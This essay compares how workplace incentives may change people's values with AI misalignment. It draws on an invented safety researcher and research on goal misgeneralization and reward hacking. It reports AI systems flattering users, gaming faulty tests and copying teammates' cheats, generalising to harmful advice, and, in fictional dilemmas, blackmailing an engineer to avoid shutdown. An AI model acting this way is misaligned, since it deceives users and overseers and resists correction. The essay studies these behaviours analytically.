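# Do incentives change people's values? The comparison with AI misalignment and its lessons for AI safety researchers

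## What counts as a change in someone's values

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its designers intended, often because they trained it on an imperfect measure of what they wanted. People also work under imperfect measures, such as salaries, promotions, citation counts and the approval of colleagues, and some people in the field suspect that these pressures change people in a similar way. They suspect this of safety researchers too, since many of them work for the companies that build the systems they worry about.

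A small example comes from a contributor to an online forum who was helping a mentor think through a problem. Whenever a remark was useful, the mentor said so. This kept interrupting the conversation, so she started snapping her fingers instead. Almost at once, the contributor noticed that they were aiming for the snaps and no longer really trying to solve the problem or say true things.

### Proxies, rewards and alignment

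The snap was a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for good ideas, which are hard to count in the middle of a conversation. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a point he made about monetary policy in 1975, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines come under pressure to maximise the measure. Snaps tracked useful remarks well enough while nobody was aiming for them, but once people were, a remark could earn a snap by sounding insightful.

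The snap may also have worked as what AI researchers call a reward, a signal that makes a learner more likely to repeat what it just did. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a chatbot this way. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them according to its reward signals, then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This procedure doesn't require the model to want the reward.

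In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thought the new signal was one of several changes that had together caused this behaviour, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. But users sometimes click thumbs-up because a response agrees with them, which makes the parallel with the snaps close.

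A fault of this kind lies in the training signal itself. Outer alignment means that the training signal matches what the AI's designers want, and a signal that rewards flattery does not. Inner alignment means that the goals the AI acquires match the training signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both terms and applied the second to a fairly narrow case, a trained model that itself searches through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. The term is now used more loosely. In a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes inner alignment as making sure that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that they will also behave well where nobody can check.

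A simple video game shows how the inner kind can fail on its own. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained AI agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

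The designers had specified the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in retelling the case that the agent got its points if and only if it collected the coin. (A flawed reward and a badly learned goal can also occur together.) But "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same play throughout training, so you couldn't tell from the agent's high score which goal it had learned. The difference showed only when the coin was moved. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it.

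### One researcher, four readings

The same difficulty arises with people. Ruth, an invented researcher, worries that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and joins an AI company to help prevent one. Part of her pay comes in shares. Three years later, she defends the company's plan to release a new model, a plan she would have opposed when she joined.

An outsider who concludes that money changed a safety researcher's values could be wrong for several reasons. She may care about the same things as before but have found that saying so hurts her. She may now think the risk is smaller. Or the outsider may have noticed a change in her team and wrongly attributed it to her.

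It is hard to tell from a decision alone whether someone's values have changed. Suppose Ruth scores a release by starting with its benefit, which she puts at 1. She subtracts the chance of a serious accident multiplied by how bad she thinks it would be, then adds whatever she personally gains by backing the release. She supports the release if the score is above zero.

| | Chance of accident | Badness of accident | Personal gain | Score |
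|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on joining | 5% | 50 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Changed behaviour | 5% | 50 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Changed beliefs | 1% | 50 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Changed values | 5% | 10 | 0 | +0.5 |

People don't decide exactly like this. All three later versions of Ruth support the release by the same margin, so we would have to observe something else to tell them apart.

**Changed behaviour, same values.** Here Ruth is responding to incentive pressure, meaning money, status, approval or job security that depends on acting or speaking in a certain way. She likes money as much as she always did, but nobody had offered her any for this before. The natural check is whether she says the same thing when it earns her nothing.

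In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes a 1958 experiment of his that used such a check. Black college freshmen in the United States heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker brought to mind but no surveillance, and one without surveillance or any reminder of the speaker. The powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence lasted without surveillance but depended on students having the speaker in mind. The credible speaker's influence did not depend on either condition.

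If Ruth defends the release in meetings and tells a friend that she would have delayed it, her behaviour has changed but her values probably haven't. The students who followed the attractive speaker suggest a less clear-cut possibility, which Kelman calls identification. Ruth might sincerely support the release while she thinks of herself as a member of the company, then find after two months away that the conviction has faded. In that case, she would not have acquired a lasting new value, even though she was sincere.

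The size of an incentive also doesn't show how deep a change is. In an earlier study, Kelman exposed seventh-grade pupils to a view about comic books that opposed their own, then had them write essays on the subject. Strong instructions and an assured reward produced the most agreement in the essays, but the pupils with more freedom changed their attitudes more.

A change in beliefs can change what someone prefers without changing her values. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), give the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may well switch brands, but she still wants healthy teeth.

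The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a simple model of such cases in 1977. Each way the world might be has a fixed value for the person, and the value of an option X is the average over all the worlds in which X happens, weighted by how probable she thinks each of them is. When she learns that some fact A is true, the weights shift and the underlying values stay put. The result is

$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X),$$

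which means that the value of X after learning A equals the value she had already placed on "X and A together". If Ruth learns that a certain safeguard works, her new opinion of the release should match her old opinion of a release with a working safeguard.

This reading can be tested. If Ruth still rates an accident at 50, she will turn against the release as soon as she thinks its chance is above 2%. If she now rates it at 10, she will support the release until she thinks the chance is above 10%. A new test that convinces her the chance is 6% would therefore change her mind only if she still rates an accident at 50. If her beliefs have changed, we would also expect her to be able to say what she learned, and colleagues with similar values and no shares to move in the same direction on seeing the same evidence. If they don't, her belief may have changed for some reason other than the evidence.

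The comparison with AI is mainly about value drift, which is a lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake that their earlier self would not endorse and that new evidence or reflection does not explain. The term comes from online discussions of AI safety, and some writers use it for any change in values, including improvements. The narrower definition is more useful here because it excludes changes that make people wiser, which don't need to be prevented.

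Some economists have doubted that values change much at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, could account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. They would look for something Ruth had always wanted, such as standing among her peers, and explain her new position as a new way of getting it. The weakness of this approach is that such an explanation is nearly always available. After enough adjustments to what a person "really" wanted all along, the stable preferences can become as ad hoc as the change they replace. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff add that self-restraint makes little sense unless people's motivations can change, since a person who plans around her future appetites assumes they might change. Stigler and Becker's approach is a useful check against seeing drift everywhere,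 but it does not show that drift never happens.

An obvious test is whether the change outlasts the incentive. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. The dealer then lays him off and offers him a car with all of them fitted. He remembers how he came to want them and chooses not to act on the desire, and Millgram concludes that it was never genuine. If Ruth resigned, sold her shares and went back to opposing such releases, we would say something similar about her.

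Persistence alone doesn't show that someone's values have changed, because habits persist too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but happened to favour creature words. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. That spread is weak evidence that the models cared about goblins. Similarly, Ruth might keep using the company's phrases for years out of habit. It would be stronger evidence of changed values if, once she had no shares and had new colleagues, she still put the chance of an accident at 5% but no longer gave up money or time to prevent one.

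**A changed group.** The outsider's claim that Ruth would once have opposed the release might rest only on her safety team's objection to a similar release three years ago. Since then the strongest objectors may have resigned and the company may have hired people who worry less, while Ruth, who quietly disagreed with the team at the time, now speaks for it. This is selection, in which a group changes because people join or leave, even though no individual changes. It is easy to confuse with socialisation, in which individuals change because of the group they have joined. Comparing the team's statements from the two years cannot distinguish selection from socialisation. That requires following the same people over time, including those who left, or finding out what Ruth herself was writing three years ago.

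In a real company, all four could happen at once, even within one person. Ruth might have lowered her estimate of the risk a little, come to care slightly less, and kept her remaining doubts to herself.

### Learning and drift

Suppose Ruth changed her mind mostly because of evidence. She has spent three years reading test results that outsiders never see, and they convinced her that safeguards she used to dismiss work well. Then she has learned something, and it would be wrong to call that drift. When she joined, she would already have preferred a release with working safeguards to no release, so her earlier self would have reached the same position after seeing the same results.

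However, not every change that follows new information is learning. News of a death can make a sociable person lose interest in company, even though it gives them no reason to think company is worth less. Ruth's three years might have changed her in either way. A run of releases without an accident is some evidence that releases are safe, and she should lower her estimate of the risk accordingly. But the run might instead wear down her dread, so that the prospect of an accident no longer troubles her even though she thinks one is just as likely as before.

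Changes that come from reflection are harder to classify than changes that come from evidence. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that what people want for its own sake can be irrational only when their wants are inconsistent, so reflection can rarely justify a new basic value. Others appeal to second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has one. Losing some of her dread might be a change Ruth would have welcomed if she had hoped, when she joined, to become less ruled by fear, but it is drift if she had feared becoming indifferent to catastrophe.

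Ruth remembers finding good arguments convincing, but she would probably remember it that way even if her shares had made her easier to persuade, so it is hard for her to tell which happened. If she asks whether her present values are better than her old ones, she has to use her present values to answer. And for three years the evidence she saw and her financial interest have favored the same conclusions, much as the coin and the right-hand wall were in the same direction during training. She would learn more from a case in which the two conflict, such as a bad test result shortly before she can sell her shares.

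## What would correspond to AI training in a human life

Ruth's shares may have affected her much as the coin affected the CoinRun agents. To argue from one case to the other, you have to say what in her life corresponds to the trainer, the signal or standard used in training, and the goal that results. There are three ways to do this, and people who make the comparison don't always say which they have in mind.

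| Mapping | Trainer | Reward or standard | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Natural selection, over many generations | Passing on genes | Human desires, such as those for sweet food, sex and friendship |
| Brain | A person's own learning, over a lifetime | Signals from inborn circuits that respond to food, pain, company and so on | That person's values |
| Employer | A company, a profession or a circle of friends | Pay, promotion, praise | What a member comes to care about |

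The comparisons of AI training to evolution and to the brain come from arguments that use people as evidence about machines. Those who suspect that safety researchers' values drift are reasoning from machines to people, and they need to compare training to the influence of an employer.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to explain how a trained system could end up with a goal of its own. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning that they and their relatives are good at passing on the genes they share. A plant can do this without having any goals. People have goals, but hardly anyone is trying to make their genes more common, and some people who could have children decide not to. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues said they did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and offered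 it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a goal can arise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much more heavily on the comparison with evolution. They base a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on it, called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use it to argue against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting for friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs. Soares gave an example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, given the food available. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. By giving people new options, technology widened a small gap between what they pursued and what had helped their ancestors survive. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful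 today.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that animals learn over billions of small steps, but everything they learned is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly shifts the mix of traits in the next generation. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the same system that will later act. On this view, evolution left people with circuits that respond to sugar, but it never trained anyone to like or dislike Oreos. A child learns to like Oreos because eating them activates those circuits. The child's own training rewarded eating Oreos and produced someone who likes them, so there is no failure to explain.

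Human lifetimes also provide far more cases to learn from, since humans evolved only once but billions of people have formed values, with somewhat different brains and upbringings. On AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Pope pointed out that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, though they learn from very different input and evolution can hardly have adapted humans to blindness. In an online comment about how learned goals relate to training, Pope gave about 66% of the weight to evidence from human lifetimes, 4% to evolution, and the rest to sources such as economics and current machine learning. Pope hadn't considered these figures very deeply, so they are best read as a rough guide to which evidence to favor.

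Yudkowsky and Soares grant that evolution and AI training differ. An online supplement to their book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, notes that love and friendship evolved among hunter-gatherers who had to cooperate, compete and find mates, and that AI training has no such pressures. This difference removes one reason to expect kindness from an AI. Another biological comparison comes from *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which likens AI training to the work of a breeder, who, unlike nature, has a goal in mind. How well evolution did also depends on what you measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by the standard of passing on genes.

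Both camps accept that a learner's goals can differ from the standard that shaped them. They disagree about how much the goals differ, how predictably, and with what results. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* observes that evolution, like other cases, is a good example for the modest claim that they can differ.

Natural selection may explain why Ruth likes money and approval at all, but it can't have changed her during three years at a company. If her values changed there, they changed through learning.

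### What reward does to a learner

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that rewarding a system does not, in general, make reward its goal. The goals it develops depend on what the reward happened to strengthen.

Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as expecting to have fun with friends, noticing that the pizza place is close, and deciding to take a bite. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not to seek reward signals for their own sake. If they had spent the walk there thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same signal would strengthen that thought, and they would become slightly more of a reward-seeker. On AXRP,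 Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes a person's values without being one of them.

Textbooks often describe this kind of learning as maximising reward. Some theorems guarantee that result, but only for a learner that explores its options far more thoroughly than any person does. Someone who explored that thoroughly would eventually try cocaine, find it extremely rewarding and go to great lengths to get more. Most people know roughly what cocaine does and stay away from it because it would wreck other things they care about.

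How far the claim applies to people is less certain. Turner was writing mainly about learners that become more likely to repeat what was rewarded, and people also plan, sometimes by imagining how good an outcome would feel. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that in a learner built like the human brain, continued learning pulls desires closer and closer to whatever the reward system scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake. The learner keeps its earlier desires only if something interrupts this process. If Byrnes is right, how long Ruth stays at the company matters a great deal, whereas on Turner's account, what she already cared about when the rewards began matters more.

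Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that a learner forms its main goals before it knows anything about reward, as children come to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. Language models, however, have read about reward before anyone starts rewarding them, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Ruth is more like the language model in this respect, because she knew what a bonus was before her first day.

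Suppose the company pays her a bonus for every safety review she finishes on time, although her managers want careful reviews. She might earn it by finding a quicker way to run a thorough test, or by skimming the last third of the results. The bonus reinforces whichever she did. If she found the quicker test, the bonus has made her a better reviewer, even though it was tied to a badly chosen measure. If she skimmed, skimming may come to seem normal to her, and she may keep doing it in a job that pays no bonus. The bonus could change how she works even if she truly doesn't do the job for the money.

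Punishment is similarly ambiguous. In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If managers punish only the lies they discover, an employee could learn either not to lie or not to get caught.

### The missing designer

When developers call an AI system misaligned, they can point to somebody's intention that it fails to meet. Nobody designed Ruth, and even if her parents hoped she would become a dentist, we wouldn't say she had malfunctioned by choosing another career.

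This is the most serious objection to the comparison, and the original definitions answer only part of it. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment in terms of the training objective, not anyone's intentions. So in principle you could find inner misalignment in a creature that nobody designed, if you knew its training objective.

People have no written training objective like the one developers specify for an AI system, so we have to infer one, and several fit. Suppose a circuit in a child's brain responds to sugar when the child is hungry, and the child comes to love lollipops. If the circuit's objective is to keep itself firing, the child is misaligned, because an electrode would stimulate the circuit more effectively and the child would still prefer the lollipop. If its objective is whatever behaviour it tends to produce, the child is perfectly aligned. Evolution has no purposes,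 so it didn't design the circuit for either objective, and no further fact about the child would settle which description is right.

Turner thinks the reward circuit's objective is its own activation, and concludes that ordinary human values are failures of inner alignment, repeated in billions of people. That is consistent, but it makes misalignment something we should mostly be glad of. Byrnes points out that a learner that predicted its own reward perfectly would find it very attractive to break into its reward system and turn the signal up as far as possible, while a learner that predicted any less well would by definition be inner-misaligned. This is an odd standard for alignment, because a fully aligned person would be something like an ideal addict.

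The employer mapping doesn't have this gap, because someone at the company chose the bonuses for a purpose. But that person isn't Ruth, so the mapping can count an outcome as a failure when she would be glad of it. Suppose the managers reward staff for meeting release dates because they want people who care about shipping products. Ruth meets the dates, takes the money and goes on caring about accidents. A colleague comes to love shipping for its own sake. By the managers' standard, training has succeeded with the colleague and failed with Ruth, who has learned to produce the rewarded behaviour without adopting the goal behind it.

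A contributor to the online dispute gave a starker example. A gay man grows up among people who punish any sign of his sexuality. After a few bad experiences, he pretends to be straight until he has the means to leave. He is misaligned with what his community rewards and deceptive about it, but few people would want to correct him.

Discovering that humans had a designer wouldn't help either. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created us and that, by mistake, we lack the desire to eat our children. They offer to correct the mistake. Even if they proved their story, we would understand what they had intended and refuse to adopt it. What a trainer intended is a separate question from whether the result should have turned out that way, and the two are easy to confuse in AI safety because the trainers are human and we are usually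 on their side.

So the causal half of the comparison still holds despite the objection. Rewards can shape people and leave them with goals that nobody intended. But the objection means we can't call the result a fault unless we bring in a standard from somewhere else.

### Standards to put in its place

One candidate is what the person valued earlier. This suits the worry about safety researchers, because many of them had definite purposes when they joined their companies, and they can write those purposes down in advance. But most people are glad that nobody held them to what they wanted at seventeen. Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Training had already shaped the earlier self, too. Ruth, for example, joined the company after two decades of marks, prizes and the approval of teachers.

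Another standard is what a person would value after careful thought. On AXRP, Pope contrasts changes that we would endorse with changes that we wouldn't. A programmer probably wouldn't object to a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but most of us want to go on being good people. This standard permits growth, which the earlier self's values alone do not. Its weakness is that whatever changed a person's values may also have changed how they judge them. Pope adds that other people's feedback influences which parts of ourselves we endorse. If so, an employer that changes what Ruth wants could also change what she would approve of wanting. Byrnes notes a cynic's version of the problem, which is that we call ourselves older and wiser because we judge our current values by those same values.

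A public mission avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or powers of reflection. If a team exists to prevent catastrophic accidents, outsiders can ask whether its members still act as though they want to prevent them. But a mission is a standard for doing a job, and someone can abandon it without any corruption of their values. Ruth might decide, after honest thought, that she cares more about global poverty, and leave. A company can also rewrite its mission, and a researcher who never changed would then start to fall short of it.

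Ruth's earlier values are the best starting point for judging whether her values have drifted, since the definition of value drift already allows for learning and reflection. The mission is a more useful standard for people who have to rely on her work and can't observe her values directly. Neither standard is as firm as a designer's specification, and anyone who claims that incentives have "misaligned" a person should state what that person is misaligned with.

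### Where people differ from models in training

People have more say in what influences them than models do, since developers largely decide which tasks a model will face. A person can foresee how an experience would change their desires and decline to have it. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Someone leading a years-long disarmament project would refuse a drug that would make them content with the world as it is, because they wouldn't finish the project if they were content. Ruth can likewise refuse the shares or take a job somewhere else.

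Choosing your surroundings helps only with influences you can foresee. Most people know what cigarettes do, but a new employee may not suspect that friendly colleagues could change what she cares about. Choosing can also deepen a tendency you already have, if you pick the job that rewards it.

People also act on different motives in different situations. Pope treats values as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain circumstances, which would explain why people hide Oreos from themselves. Someone who wants to be healthy while writing a shopping list, but wants an Oreo on seeing one, has good reason to keep them out of sight, whereas someone with a single, consistent set of preferences would not. Ruth's salary and promotions therefore influence one part of a life that also includes friends, family and perhaps a former supervisor whose opinion she values. Some of these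 people reward her for exactly what the company discourages. If Byrnes is right that other people's approval is itself a powerful reward, they could offset much of the company's influence.

Some desires don't come from past rewards. Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and ran from the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with the water had been bad. They had learned where the salt was, and an inborn mechanism made them want it when they seemed to need it. If past rewards alone had produced their desires, the rats would have kept avoiding the sprayer.

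None of these differences is absolute. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable AI would also try to protect its goals from further training. And people who resist an influence aren't necessarily immune to it, since even those who know all about cigarettes get addicted. But the differences do weaken the comparison between employment and AI training. A company can reward only a small part of what its staff do, at long intervals, and the staff know it is happening and can quit.

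### What the comparison predicts

Much of what the comparison implies about people came from psychology. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards, grew partly out of theories of animal and human behaviour. Dog trainers know that a sound that regularly comes before a treat becomes rewarding in itself. The same process can explain, without reference to AI, why a researcher whose papers win praise might begin to enjoy counting papers.

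A more distinctive prediction is that if bonuses for meeting release dates have given Ruth a new goal and not just a habit, she should find new ways to pursue it when her situation changes, much as the CoinRun agents ran skilfully past the coin. Soares's point about Oreos implies that the results should also get worse as she gains more options.

Suppose Ruth leaves to run a non-profit that pays no bonuses and lets her set the schedule. On the ordinary view of incentives, her attachment to deadlines should fade. If the comparison with AI holds, the attachment should be easiest to see in this job, and she would invent deadlines nobody had asked for and give up safety checks to meet them. A psychologist who thinks people can absorb an employer's goals might also expect the attachment to last, but would have less reason to expect the harm to grow with her freedom.

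## What AI models learn when cheating is rewarded

AI researchers can reward a model for taking a shortcut, move it to an unfamiliar setting, and see whether it has learned anything more than the shortcut. This is close to rerunning Ruth's three years with different bonuses, which nobody can do.

Many of the recent experiments involve reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, and checks the program with five tests. The model can get full marks by writing a program that sorts, or by writing one that recognises the five test lists and prints the right answer for each.

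### From one shortcut to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The study found that when a model learned such hacks in realistic training, the effects spread to unrelated tasks. The model still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), found that learning hacks on harmless tasks can also lead to misconduct on other tasks.

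Training can change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model was imitating examples and earned no reward, so the experiment is more about the effects of training on bad examples than about incentives.

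The hypothesis about people is that a small dishonesty at work spreads into the rest of their conduct. If Ruth skims the last third of her test results and gets her bonus, she might start misleading people in small ways elsewhere. The experiments on models can't confirm this, because they show only that one kind of learner can generalise in this way. Ruth is a different kind of learner, with several decades of other conduct behind her.

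The spread can also be easy to miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on ordinary recipes, except that every recipe with fish also included a poisonous ingredient. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about making a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

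The insecure code had larger effects. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. When the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a piece of code, 25% were misaligned. When training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 examples of good conduct, prompts with cues from the coding examples still brought the misconduct back.

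If people work like this, someone could be scrupulous with friends and family and still cut corners in settings that resemble the job where cutting corners was rewarded. That fits Pope's view of values as influences that are active only in certain circumstances. It would also make drift harder to detect, because Ruth could behave very well in a new job that is nothing like the old one. Only observing people could show whether they do this.

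### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. In their tests, these models showed no emergent misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the wider misconduct. What the conversation implied about the assistant that wrote the code seemed to matter.

Several teams have turned this observation into a training method. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer who knows that a coding task has a flawed test might tell the model that exploiting the flaw is fine. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour and about as much of the useful skill. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models.

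Surprisingly, telling a model to cheat does not necessarily make it a worse cheat. One explanation is that the instructions change what the reward reinforces. If they permit cheating, a model that cheats is still doing as it was told, so the reward strengthens obedience along with cheating. If they forbid it, the same reward strengthens a willingness to break rules.

The other, more mechanical explanation is that training changes a model only as much as it must to make the rewarded response likely. A prompt that asks for the behaviour already makes that response much more likely, so training changes the model less. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection when used during training, as this explanation predicts. The reverse also seems to hold. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports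 that training on good conduct was more effective when the model was first told to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. That instruction made the good response less likely, so the model presumably had to learn more to produce it.

If the first explanation is right, an act should change a person more when they see it as a violation. Suppose Ruth's manager tells her that a quick skim is enough for low-risk systems. She may skim those and remain careful with everything else. If she skims them in secret instead, she may start to think of herself as someone who cuts corners, and act accordingly. But open permission could plausibly change her more, because it might erase the standard that hiding the skimming reminds her of. We can't settle which is right for people with an experiment on a language model. And if the mechanical explanation accounts for most of the effect, the result has little to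 do with guilt or self-image.

Permission also worked less well than the first tests suggested. Anders notes in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that some misalignment remained in Anthropic's 2025 study even when the prompts permitted cheating, and that the model kept cheating after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with permission behaved well on the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even an innocent prompt of similar form, or one with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a later variant in which the training prompts contained an invented word, and cues resembling those prompts again increased misconduct.

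The first explanation doesn't easily account for the results from prompts with the opposite meaning. If the models were responding to the permission's meaning, a prohibition shouldn't cue them to misbehave. It seems more likely that they partly learned to associate misconduct with a certain kind of prompt. The effect was weaker, though still present, when models trained on their own responses or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train their products.

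Anders also warns that permission may lose its effect. If every training prompt recommends the shortcut, a model gains nothing by reading that part of the prompt, and may learn to take the shortcut whether or not the prompt recommends it. Something similar happens in offices when an exception that a manager once granted for a deadline becomes normal practice.

Anders proposes giving models a fairly harmless motive for cheating before the flawed training starts, such as a wish to score well on the current task, like a student's wish for good grades. Developers could then satisfy that wish by promising the model full marks whatever it does. Anders has not yet reported any results. Similarly, guaranteeing Ruth her bonus should remove the temptation to skim if she skims for the money. It would do nothing if skimming has become a reflex, and Anders acknowledges that the proposal for models has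 the same weakness.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

The models described so far worked alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put models in teams, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents (models that can use tools and work through a task on their own). Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore either fail the test or report it.

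When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used for most of the experiments. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

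Vaid did not train the models, so their weights stayed fixed, and whatever made the agents cheat was in their context at the time. Of the four readings of Ruth, this is closest to changed behaviour.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treated the label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the accepted cheat in the record was followed by a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision. Of 68 lone agents given a single sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason in their written reasoning.

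Vaid also considers a more mundane explanation, which is that agents learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass. Several results support this. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, nearly as many as the 84 of 84 that copied a teammate's. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require a teammate. Permission and a working method probably both contributed.

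The habit of cheating carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, but only weakly to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment, Vaid let cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, where it reached 30% of agents on the first problem when honest agents stayed silent. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

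Warnings reduced cheating if they came before the check had accepted a cheat, but most agents ignored them afterwards. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That fell to 18 when an honest teammate sent a message naming the rule and the faulty test. In a direct comparison using identical warnings, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled and 82% when it had been accepted.

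For a safety team, this suggests that one corner-cutting review that managers visibly approve does more damage than several that they don't, and that a colleague's objection matters most before the approval. Psychologists had found well before these experiments that people are more likely to break rules after seeing others do so. Vaid used that research to predict what the agents would do, so the agents' behaviour is hardly new evidence about people. The point about the timing of objections is less familiar and would need to be tested on human teams.

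### Which lessons carry over

If the effects of bad training can spread to new situations, the effects of good training might too. Older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

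| Training examples | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar cases, with responses that reason more about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

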